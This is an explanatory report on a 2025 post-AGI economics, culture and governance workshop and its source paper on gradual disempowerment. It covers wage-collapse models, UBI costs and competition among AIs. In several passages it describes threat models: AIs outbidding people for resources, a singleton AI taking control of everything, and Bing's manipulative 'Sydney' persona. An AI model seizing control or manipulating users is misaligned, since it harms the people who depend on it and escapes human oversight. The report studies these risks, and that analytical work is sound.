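# The Post-AGI Culture, Economics and Governance workshop, San Diego, December 2025

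## What was the workshop, and was it part of NeurIPS?

The Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance was a one-day meeting in San Diego on Wednesday 3 December 2025. It was about what happens to people's incomes, values and political influence after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. The workshop took place in the same week as NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning research conferences, but was not part of it. Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) invited applications on 28 October in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. Admission was free and by invitation only, and they told applicants they did not need to register for NeurIPS because the workshop was a separate event, "co-located" with the conference.

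NeurIPS ran all its official San Diego workshops on 6 and 7 December, and its listings do not include the Post-AGI workshop. The workshop is also missing from the programme for Mexico City, where NeurIPS (2025) held further workshops on 30 November and 1 December. The timetable also suggests that it was not an official workshop, because NeurIPS required those to finish accepting or rejecting contributions by 22 September, five weeks before the Post-AGI call went out. NeurIPS also posted a general warning on its home page that it neither authorises nor endorses events missing from its website.

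The October call sought attendees. There is no sign of a call for papers or a list of accepted papers, and the draft programme consisted of invited talks, lightly moderated breakout discussions and time for one-to-one conversations. So no reviewers vetted the arguments, and the lasting record is mostly video and transcript. The organisers also picked the audience, so reports of what "participants" thought describe a selected group. A similarly named event with different organisers, P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026), did accept papers. It was an official workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, held in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026.

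### The paper behind the workshops

Three of the five San Diego organisers had already written a paper together, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work and participation that all three depend on. The paper's six authors were Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas of Telic Research, Nora Ammann of ACS and Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus, David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto.

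This paper describes an AI catastrophe in which nobody seizes control, unlike most earlier writing, which imagined something abrupt, such as a machine taking over or a terrorist using one to build a weapon. It starts by asking why economies, states and cultures mostly give people a tolerable share of what they want. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control these institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other part is that the institutions have always needed human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably able and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

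Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can buy coffee because others pay for their work. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and they also lose their power as customers unless there is redistribution on a scale no country has tried. Firms have several reasons to replace workers with AI. Those that insist on human oversight lose to faster rivals. A trained AI can be copied for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but they have few such obligations for software. Once a job looks likely to be automated, fewer people train for it, which makes automation more necessary when it comes.

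Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome and a severe one. In the mild outcome, people are richer than today and live on capital or a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone), but a growing share of the economy serves goals they did not choose. In the severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the country's economic statistics look excellent.

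The cultural version of the argument is evolutionary. Ideas have needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. If AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas among themselves, more harmful ideas could last. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, the text ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out a similar character in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm was small.

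On this account, states became more generous, building schools and extending political rights, because rulers needed taxpayers, educated workers and motivated soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to care whether its citizens have a say.

The authors argue that the three worries are linked because each loss makes the others harder to stop. Voters might use the state to protect their incomes, but the companies that gain from replacing workers can spend part of the gain on lobbying and influencing public opinion, get friendlier rules, and grow richer still. The authors think this could end in a permanent loss of human control and possibly in extinction, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

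The argument relies on mechanisms and historical analogy, without measuring how strong any of the mechanisms is. Its first half is persuasive, because institutions plainly depend on people and that dependence gives people leverage. It is harder to show that people who lost this leverage would lose everything. Votes, laws and property rights would still exist after the last job disappeared, and the case that they would then fail rests almost entirely on the feedback between economy, culture and state. If nobody has seen a society that could do without its people, then nobody has seen deliberate control fail in one either. *Why do we need social singularity*, a critique from August 2026, groups the paper with work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others, and argues that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose ground. But a society whose customers had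 no money, or whose politics had broken down, might not keep building data centres on schedule.

Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so that an economy is "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want. In these terms, their central claim is that even if every AI were aligned with its designer, the economy as a whole could still drift away from what people want, because having an obedient AI in every firm would not reduce the competition between firms.

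### Vancouver, July 2025

Four of the six authors took the question to a first workshop, Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, in Vancouver on 14 July 2025. An equilibrium is a situation that lasts because no person, firm, state or AI gains by departing from it alone. In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), the organisers asked which arrangements that are good for people, "if any", would last in this sense. They also asked whether matching each AI to one human would be enough to solve global coordination problems, and how we could tell from evidence available now which future we are heading for.

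The formal status of the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop is less certain than that of its successor. It took place during ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), a set of notes by an attendee, describes it as "at" the conference and names Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit as organisers. But the organisers' announcement mentions neither ICML nor papers, and it directed people to an expression-of-interest form. That looks like the arrangement they later used in San Diego, so "at ICML" may mean only that the workshop was held in the same city and week, though this is not proof either way.

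Thirteen speakers gave talks, some only five minutes long. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened by asking whether goodness can compete with agents bent on copying themselves as fast as possible. The sharpest exchange was between two talks on states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technology can erode welfare. They argue that institutions affect both how well people live and how well a society competes, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that looks harmless can then lower wellbeing if it gives an advantage to institutions that treat people worse. Schaeffer could not decide whether this was a platitude or plainly wrong. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model in which two competing states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare. That result depends heavily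 on there being only two states, so it might apply to a contest between two AI powers but not to one among dozens of states.

Duvenaud ended *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) by regretting that the organisers had not pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. Duvenaud had heard no especially plausible path on which human interests survive, and worried that a calm day of talks would suggest to outsiders that experts had the problem under control. Duvenaud also used the post to announce the December meeting and ask readers what it should focus on.

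### Who organised and who backed the San Diego meeting

For the December workshop, Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit worked with Stephen Casper, of MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute, and Maria Kostylew, whose institution the announcements don't list. Ammann did not co-write the October call.

In *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute says it supported the July meeting. The institute is at the University of Toronto, and Duvenaud holds a chair there. The institute does not specify whether the support was money, staff or something else. It advertises the December meeting in the same article but claims no part in it.

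There is less evidence about ACS's involvement. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes it as a research group on agency, complex systems and AI alignment. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, Charles University's outline of related research at the university, lists Kulveit as coordinator and Ammann as a contributor. Neither of the organisers' two calls mentions ACS. A reader commenting on one of the December recordings credited such material to the "ACS and gradual disempowerment crowd". That is a fair description of the people, but neither the comment nor an organiser's job is evidence that ACS sponsored the workshop or paid for any of it.

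### What the organisers assumed and asked

Duvenaud and colleagues set two assumptions, that AI will eventually transform the world and that people will be able to control or align advanced AI. The word "eventually" avoids disputes about dates. The second assumption is the bigger concession, since it rules out the disaster many AI safety researchers fear most, in which a system turns on its makers. It still leaves open everything people might do to one another with obedient machines. A perfectly controlled AI serves whoever controls it, so people who control none have no assurance that it will serve them.

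The three themes follow the three parts of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Under economics, the organisers asked what happens when machines can do essentially all economically important tasks, both physical and intellectual. They also asked how to redistribute economic power in a way that politics can sustain, and what life without work would be like. The questions on culture were about AIs that help make and spread it. The organisers asked what becomes of art and companionship when the artificial version is more compelling, and what happens if AIs develop a parallel culture of their own. The main question on governance was how to keep people involved when machines are more efficient and better at the job. The organisers also asked what governments would have to do to offset AI's other effects, and what good things might become possible once powerful AI is widely available.

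In August the workshop's title was "Post-AGI Culture, Economics, and Governance", but by October it listed economics first. Both titles refer to the same meeting.

The speaker list changed more. Duvenaud published twelve names in August, two of them tentative. The October draft omitted four of the twelve and added Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on the economic disruption AI may cause.

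| Speaker | August 2025 list | October 2025 draft programme |
|---|---|---|
| Anton Korinek, University of Virginia | Tentative | The economics of transformative AI |
| Alex Tamkin, Anthropic | Yes | Automation versus augmentation |
| Anders Sandberg, Institute for Futures Studies | Yes | "Cyborg Leviathans and Human Niche Construction" |
| Beren Millidge, Zyphra | Yes | When competition leads to recognisable values |
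| Anna Yelizarova, Windfall Trust | No | What a universal basic income would entail |
| Ivan Vendrov, Midjourney | Yes | "Supercooperation" as an alternative to superintelligence |
| Iason Gabriel, Google DeepMind | Yes | Resisting disempowerment |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Carnegie Mellon University | Yes | Taking post-AGI human power seriously |
| Deger Turan, Metaculus | Yes | Mechanisms for a slow loss of control |
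| Max Tegmark, MIT and Future of Life Institute | Yes | Absent |
| Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | Tentative | Absent |
| Michiel Bakker, Google DeepMind and MIT | Yes | Absent |
| Wil Cunningham, Google DeepMind and University of Toronto | Yes | Absent |

The October draft programme shows only who was expected to speak, and these organisers' plans had changed before. Emmett Shear and Rif A. Saurous were on the list announced for July, but neither is in Duvenaud's list of the talks given. For December, published transcripts confirm talks by Korinek and Millidge. The organisers introduced Korinek's talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, only as a recent lecture, but one of them confirmed in a comment that it was the first recording they had posted from the December workshop. Korinek's aside about listening to "people like Anders" suggests that Sandberg was in the room, though not that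 Sandberg spoke. The organisers titled the other transcript *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, and *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026) confirms the city and the date and links to a video. For the other seven people on the October programme, the draft needs support from attendees' recollections.

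## What happens to wages and wealth if machines can do all the work?

The economist Anton Korinek argued at the workshop that people earn good wages because labour is scarce, and that AI could end that scarcity. Before the Industrial Revolution, land limited production. Populations grew until an extra worker produced only about as much as that worker ate, so most people lived at subsistence and the lords who controlled the land held power. Machines then greatly increased production, and people could build them faster than they could raise new workers. As a result, labour became the scarce input, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold.

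AI could make labour reproducible too. A firm that needs more workers could start another server farm or build another robot, and if a machine can do someone's job, competition pushes that person's wage towards the cost of the machine. Korinek said there is no economic law that new technology must create good jobs. New technology did so for 200 years because workers were the scarce input, and nothing guarantees they will stay scarce.

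Korinek's argument predates the workshop. The same three ages appear in Korinek's 2024 slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, and Korinek gave a lecture also called *The Economics of Transformative AI* at the San Francisco Fed in April 2025.

### How much growth to expect

Korinek suggested estimating growth after AGI by asking how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves. If they took two years, growth would be about 41% a year. AI research could speed this up, because better software and hardware supply more AI labour, which can then improve the software and hardware again.

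Korinek also gave reasons for caution. If making something takes 100 steps and machines can do 99 of them, the last step limits output, although firms can usually find ways to use less of whatever is scarce. Only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work, so an AI that could do all of that and nothing physical would make only that part much more efficient, which isn't enough for a dramatic takeoff. But it would give investors a strong reason to automate the physical part.

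Korinek contrasted this with the view of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who by Korinek's account expects AI to add 0.07% a year to growth. The published figure is slightly lower and covers only total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise this by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064% a year. Korinek's number probably comes from an earlier draft, since Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes an abstract that gives 0.71%. Acemoglu's estimate for GDP is higher, at 0.93 to 1.16% over the decade, because he expects firms to invest more as well.

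Acemoglu takes 20% of US labour tasks as exposed to AI, assumes firms can profitably use AI for 23% of those, and puts the average cost saving at 14.4%. Multiplying the three gives 0.66%. The savings estimate comes from experiments published in 2023, with much weaker models than today's, and Acemoglu leaves out any transformation of science because he considers it unlikely within ten years. So this is a forecast for a decade without AGI, and we can learn almost nothing from it about what AGI would do.

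Other near-term estimates vary widely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of extra annual growth of 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from a 2023 paper that Korinek co-wrote. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figure with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, which is based on use of its Claude models. The two estimates assume that AI can affect roughly the same amount of work, but they differ on the speedup, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times in laboratory experiments and 9 to 12 times in the usage data. People presumably bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the higher figure may not apply to the rest of their work.

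### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In Korinek's account, better technology and more machines raise wages by making workers more productive, while automation lowers them by giving workers' tasks to machines. Many workers could gain for a while, but Korinek thinks automation's effect will very likely outweigh the other two once AGI arrives. Since most adults who can work already do, the long-run damage should be mainly lower pay, with much less change in the number of jobs.

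Korinek showed a simulation from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The paper divides work into very small tasks, ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each, and assumes that machines take over the least demanding tasks first. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Early automation therefore helps workers. They concentrate on the tasks machines can't yet do, so output rises while they remain hard to replace. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks that are left, where one more person adds little. Eventually some have to work on tasks that machines can also do, where they earn no more than a machine would cost.

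Here is a small example, as an illustration and not a forecast. Let K be the amount of capital (machines), L the number of workers and Φ the automated share of tasks. If tasks are moderately hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), Korinek and Suh's formula for output becomes

Y = [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]⁻¹

With K = 10 and L = 1, the wage, meaning what a little more labour adds to output, is Y²(1 − Φ)².

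| Automated share of tasks | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 10/11 and above | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The formula applies only until 10/11 of tasks are automated. Beyond that, output stays at 11 and the wage at 1 as machines take over more tasks. Workers get 1/11 of output and the owners of capital get the rest. In this example, the wage peaks at about 70% automation. The simulation Korinek showed makes tasks harder to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.2), so wages climb until about 80% automation and then fall by about 85%. Korinek told the audience that this was one simulation with specific parameter values, meant to show that workers could do well for a long time before their fortunes suddenly reversed.

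Workers in the example end up with the wage they had before any automation, but today's workers are not starting from that wage. Korinek and Suh's main simulations begin with machines already doing 61% of tasks. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.40, which falls by nearly two thirds, to 0.50, after full automation.

Those simulations also let capital grow. If automation continues at roughly its historical pace, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep up. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end of that period, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If the takeover takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, once there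 are enough machines to make people scarce again.

Korinek and Suh point out that society could choose to keep human priests and judges, and that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital can't keep growing fast enough, and labor eventually stops being scarce even if some tasks always remain human.

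### Automation and augmentation

Economists often distinguish automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, from augmentation, in which it makes the worker more productive. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic was due to speak on "the fractal nature" of this distinction, according to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. No recording or matching publication seems to be public, so it is unclear what Tamkin argued.

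Automation can be hard to distinguish from augmentation. An AI that writes a programmer's tests automates the testing but augments the programmer, so the label depends on how much of the work one considers. Acemoglu faced this problem because the data on tasks exposed to AI do not reliably separate the two. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first and lowers them later, so evidence that AI currently helps workers wouldn't show what will happen to wages near full automation.

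In another talk, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Tamkin proposed measuring when people hand control to AI agents, how much their skills decay, and how easily they could take control back. These measurements could show whether workers augmented by AI are becoming replaceable.

### Testing the unemployment forecast

Korinek introduced the labour market with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Korinek himself sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, according to the Richmond Fed.

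Amodei's range ends in 2030, so low unemployment before then would not refute the forecast. It also would not refute Korinek's main prediction, which is about wages after machines can do nearly everything. Pay can fall while unemployment is low, and the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. A slow year for graduate hiring would not confirm a collapse that occurs in the model at 80% automation.

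### Cheap goods, cheaper labour

Korinek answers the common reassurance that AI will make everything cheap by pointing out that what people can buy depends on how far prices fall relative to wages. If wages fall by 90% and food prices by 50%, an hour's wage buys a fifth of the food it did before. If food prices fell by 95% instead, the reduced wage would buy twice as much as before. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, and producing food takes a lot of energy.

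Cheaper energy might not help workers either. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of running a machine, cheaper energy lowers that cost and wages fall with it. In the extreme case where energy is almost the only cost, wages would no longer cover a person's food once a machine could do an hour of that person's work on less energy than it takes to feed them for an hour.

Korinek dislikes the term "post-scarcity" because economists call anything with a price above zero scarce, and even a very rich economy would have prices. People in 1800 could hardly have imagined being twenty times richer, yet their descendants, who are that rich, still worry about paying the bills.

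### Paying for a world without wages

The baseline model by Korinek and Suh has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, it collects the income from the machines and ends up much richer. In reality, many people own almost no capital, so whether they gain depends on redistribution.

Governments now rely heavily on taxing labour. Korinek, drawing on a paper with Lockwood, proposed moving first to taxes on consumption and eventually to taxes on the accumulation of AI capital. A consumption tax also reaches people who live on investments. But its revenue would shrink relative to the economy if owners kept putting their income into more machines, which is a good reason to tax the capital itself later.

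Korinek thinks an economy could go a long way in that direction, because it doesn't need human customers. It could be "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", though Korinek added that this isn't what we want. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay proposing a global dividend from AI wealth, Yelizarova suggests that governments may have to redistribute to stop consumer demand from collapsing. If machines can be the customers too, governments will be under less pressure to do so.

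Yelizarova was scheduled to speak at the workshop on universal basic income (UBI). No recording or text of the talk seems to be public, but Raymond Douglas's published takeaways credit Yelizarova with pointing out that a proper global UBI is enormously expensive. A reader objected that AI would create so much wealth that 1% of AI companies could support everyone on Earth, especially if physical labour became perhaps 10 times cheaper and cognitive labour 1,000 times cheaper. Douglas replied that a global UBI would be incredibly expensive now and would require massive taxes, massive growth or some of each. Even a small share of future GDP could be a tremendous sum, and people might have little leverage by the time they needed it.

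Some rough numbers help. The world has about 8.3 billion people and produces about $120 trillion a year.

| | $1,000 each per year | $12,000 each per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | $8.3 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Gross cost as a share of world output | 7% | 83% |
| Net transfer, in the illustration below | $4.2 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Gross cost as a share of an economy ten times larger | 0.7% | 8% |

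Gross cost is all the money the scheme pays out. Net cost is smaller, because higher taxes would take back some or all of what many people receive. Suppose a flat income tax funds the UBI, and the poorest three quarters of people earn a quarter of the world's income. They would get 75% of the payments and pay 25% of the tax, so half the gross cost would move from richer to poorer people. These income shares are illustrative, and a different tax would give a different result.

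A comment on *UBI isn't designed for technological unemployment* argues that if the US paid everyone $1 million and charged everyone a $1 million head tax, the programme would cost $300 trillion on paper but almost nothing in practice, because nobody's incentives would change. That is correct, but the scheme would also help nobody. A UBI that helps poor people needs richer people to pay more than they get back. To give everyone $12,000, the flat tax would have to take 83% of all income before funding any other public spending, and people would not keep working and investing as they do now.

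Yelizarova's point therefore holds for today's economy at $12,000, but much less so at $1,000. The objection holds if the economy grows enough. At 3% a year, the world economy would take nearly 80 years to grow tenfold, and at the 18% in Korinek and Suh's simulations, it would take about 14. But 1% of AI companies' income would be far too little. Paying everyone $12,000 from that share would require the companies' income to be more than 80 times current world output. Lower prices would reduce the cash people need, though only for things that AI makes cheaper.

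Yelizarova's essay is closer to the objector's view than Douglas's summary suggests. Yelizarova answers the complaint that there isn't enough money by pointing to new wealth and cheaper goods, and proposes starting with the poorest communities, but also warns that purchasing power could fall faster than prices. The essay cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion going to the Global South outside China. Even the $1,000 payment would use up more than half of the $15.7 trillion.

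In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare UBI with two other ways to share the wealth. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital and distributes the returns. Universal basic capital gives people the assets themselves. They argue that the main difference is control. Someone with a UBI depends on the state to keep paying, while someone with shares can vote them and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. People could buy shares with their UBI, but Trammell and Ho worry that some would save too little or invest badly.

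### What the models take for granted

Jan Kulveit, one of the workshop's organisers, makes a more basic criticism in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay separate from the workshop. Kulveit argues that most economic modelling of the world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading because, although the mathematics is usually right, economists carry over assumptions that are safe only in a human economy.

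One such assumption is the division between capital and labour. A tractor makes a farmer more productive but can't learn a new job, and nobody can quickly make another farmer. AI systems might be both quick to produce and able to learn new jobs, and people might own them or they might own themselves. If they own capital and have goals, their spending should probably count as consumption, and the economy could then literally be "for the machines". Kulveit also questions whether human preferences would stay stable around much more capable systems, given how easily parents can change what a five-year-old wants. Most models also assume property rights, which depend on a state willing and able to enforce them.

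Kulveit's most concrete example is comparative advantage, the argument that people will always find work because even a superior worker can't do everything at once. The argument holds for human experts, whose time is limited. But if a firm can start another copy of an AI, a person can earn no more than the extra copy would cost. The theory would still be true if wages fell to one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At that level, small frictions, such as a person being too slow to work alongside machines, could make hiring anyone pointless.

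Kulveit also calculates that a forecast relying on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, holds in only 0.6% of cases. That figure is right only if the assumptions are independent and any wrong one ruins the conclusion, which is too harsh on many models. A commenter on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* similarly objected that AI consumers or changeable human preferences do not weaken predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share. In reply, Kulveit named Acemoglu and Trammell as examples of the problem and Korinek as the central example of an economist who avoids it.

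The commenter has a good point about wages. The wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe requires only that machines can do the work and that there are enough of them, regardless of who owns them or what people want to buy. Kulveit's criticism is a stronger objection to the proposed remedies than to the wage argument, because taxing AI capital or paying a global UBI requires a state that can still collect taxes from the machines' owners.

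## Could human values survive competition among many AIs?

Taxing and redistributing AI wealth works only as long as powerful agents, whether people or machines, want everyone else to have some of it. Competition could eliminate the agents that want this. Joe Carlsmith raised this problem at the July workshop in "Can Goodness Compete?" Anyone who spends resources on beauty, leisure or looking after the weak has less left for growth. If the competition lasts long enough, the agents that spend everything on growth might end up owning nearly everything.

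Carlsmith split the problem into four parts. Schaeffer arrived too late to take notes on the first, but a longer version of the talk, which Carlsmith gave in San Francisco the same month, starts with whether people can compete as workers. Carlsmith thinks that in the long run they can't. But a person's values can do well even if the person is useless as a worker. Parents who can't fight can keep their children safe by hiring a security guard, and people might similarly have AIs compete for them.

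Those AIs could still lose because of what Carlsmith calls alignment taxes. Building an AI with good aims may take more time and money than building one carelessly. The aims themselves can also be a handicap, since an AI that won't lie may lose to a dishonest competitor.

Competition could also lead to races that leave everyone worse off, such as an arms race, or a rush to colonise space in which each side wastes huge amounts of energy to get there first. All sides would rather slow down, so they have a reason to make a binding agreement, though Schaeffer said it was "not at all clear" how likely this was to succeed.

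Carlsmith thinks the hardest version of the problem would remain even if everyone were good at making agreements. The researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy a ruthless rival's strategy. If so, someone who wants a happy world and an AI that wants only paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually made with them.

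But suppose some agents are like locusts, and want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would gladly sign a treaty against that, because a burnt galaxy can't become paperclips, but the locust would refuse because it likes burning galaxies. Nor could the paperclip maker compete by copying the locust, because it would use up everything it hoped to save.

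One remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to stop locusts from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need some restrictions like this, but he finds them frightening because someone would need enough power to police everyone else.

### One powerful AI or trillions

Millidge's December keynote gives a more hopeful answer. It begins with two possible futures. In "AI monotheism", one AI improves itself until it is far more capable than all the others and takes control of everything. This AI is a singleton, an agent so powerful that no other agent or coalition can check it. Whether people flourish or die then depends on whether its makers aligned it successfully. In "AI polytheism", no AI gets that far ahead, and perhaps trillions of them compete economically or militarily. Millidge thinks the second future is more likely, because extra intelligence usually brings diminishing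 returns, and says people have thought much less about it.

The best-known pessimistic account of a world like this is Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". In one of its examples, rats on an island have time to make art while food is plentiful. Once there are as many rats as the island can feed, the ones that make art raise fewer young than the ones that don't, and the artists die out. This is Malthusian competition, the process that kept most people at subsistence before the Industrial Revolution. AIs might reach the limit of their resources quickly because they can copy themselves so fast. Any value that diverted resources from competing would then disappear, and the AIs would all end up pursuing power and reproduction.

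Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay doesn't properly separate traps that everyone would like to escape from contests that some agents are happy to be in. Rats that love art might agree to have fewer young, but a rat that only wants descendants would not. Showing that values put an agent at a disadvantage also doesn't show that those values will vanish. *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* models a trade-off between competitiveness and human values, but the trade-off alone doesn't imply that the world will drift towards competitiveness. The drift follows from how the model defines competitiveness, which resembles the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that evolution favours whatever competes best.

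### What evolution did

Millidge uses nature to test Alexander's argument, because Malthusian competition has been going on there for billions of years. Plankton are enormously varied, even though they live in a fairly uniform ocean and all need much the same things. Alexander's argument would lead us to expect one super-plankton to have replaced all the rest.

Millidge gives several reasons for this. Improving at one thing brings diminishing returns. An organism has limited energy, so it can't use the same energy for both speed and armour, and different species specialise in different things. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. Finally, when one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to politicians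 ganging up on whoever is about to take over.

This is good evidence against a future of identical AIs, but much weaker evidence that anything we care about would survive, because an ecosystem can stay diverse while any particular species in it dies out. The energy limit may also matter less for software, because an AI can turn the resources it gains into copies of itself much more easily than a fish can. A commenter on the transcript described "zombie dynamics", in which an AI that gets more chips runs more copies of itself, and the copies go after more chips.

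Millidge admits that plankton presumably have no values, but points to humans, whose ancestors also evolved under harsh competition and became capable of love and kindness. Millidge's explanation is that when everyone is fighting alone, a few who cooperate as a group will beat the individuals. But groups fall apart if their members cheat, so a lasting group needs ways to keep its members honest.

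On this account, many human feelings help solve that problem. Friendship gives people partners who will help them when they are in trouble. Anger makes people punish cheats even when it would be easier to let the matter go, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes much more powerful than the rest. (Play and curiosity instead make animals explore.) Many other mammals have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

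Societies then turn these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism, and teach them to children. This could make alignment easier, because AI language models learn from text in which people have expressed those ideas. That training at least explains why the models understand human values so well, though a model can understand values without holding them.

Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about slack, the spare resources that let agents do things that don't help them compete. Alexander thinks slack leaves room for art and kindness, while Millidge thinks it mostly leads to random drift and that most random changes make things worse.

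### When cooperation pays

Millidge does not expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere, and lists six conditions for them. The table gives each condition and a way AIs might break it.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power | The others can restrain any one agent by banding together | One AI becomes stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Both sides profit from dealing with each other | Two AIs each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, and need the same metal |
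| A need to deter cheating | Loyalty and anger at cheats have a use | AIs read each other's thoughts, so cheating becomes impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats pay for it later | AIs merge, split and copy themselves, so it is unclear who cheated |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate and make plans together | AIs talk too fast for people to take part |
| Limited computing power | A rule such as "don't steal" is cheaper than judging each case | AIs work out every time whether stealing would pay |

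Millidge expects AIs to remember and communicate better than people, so the problems in those two rows come from combining that view with other parts of the talk. Breaking a condition isn't always bad. If nobody could cheat, many human values would be less useful, but Millidge suggests this might be a kind of utopia.

The conditions about power and memory are easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation. Suppose two AIs deal with each other in rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If there is only one round, each AI does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1.

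Now let p be the chance that there is another round after each one. Suppose each AI cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. If both always cooperate, each can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

An AI that cheats straight away gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/2.

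If the chance of another round is 90%, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating only 14.

This depends on the victim being able to retaliate. Suppose one AI is so strong that retaliation hardly hurts it, and let d be what it gets in each round after it cheats. Cooperation is then worthwhile for that AI only if p is at least 2/(5 − d).

| What the strong AI gets per round after cheating | Chance of another round needed for it to cooperate |
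|---|---|
| 1 (retaliation works fully) | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

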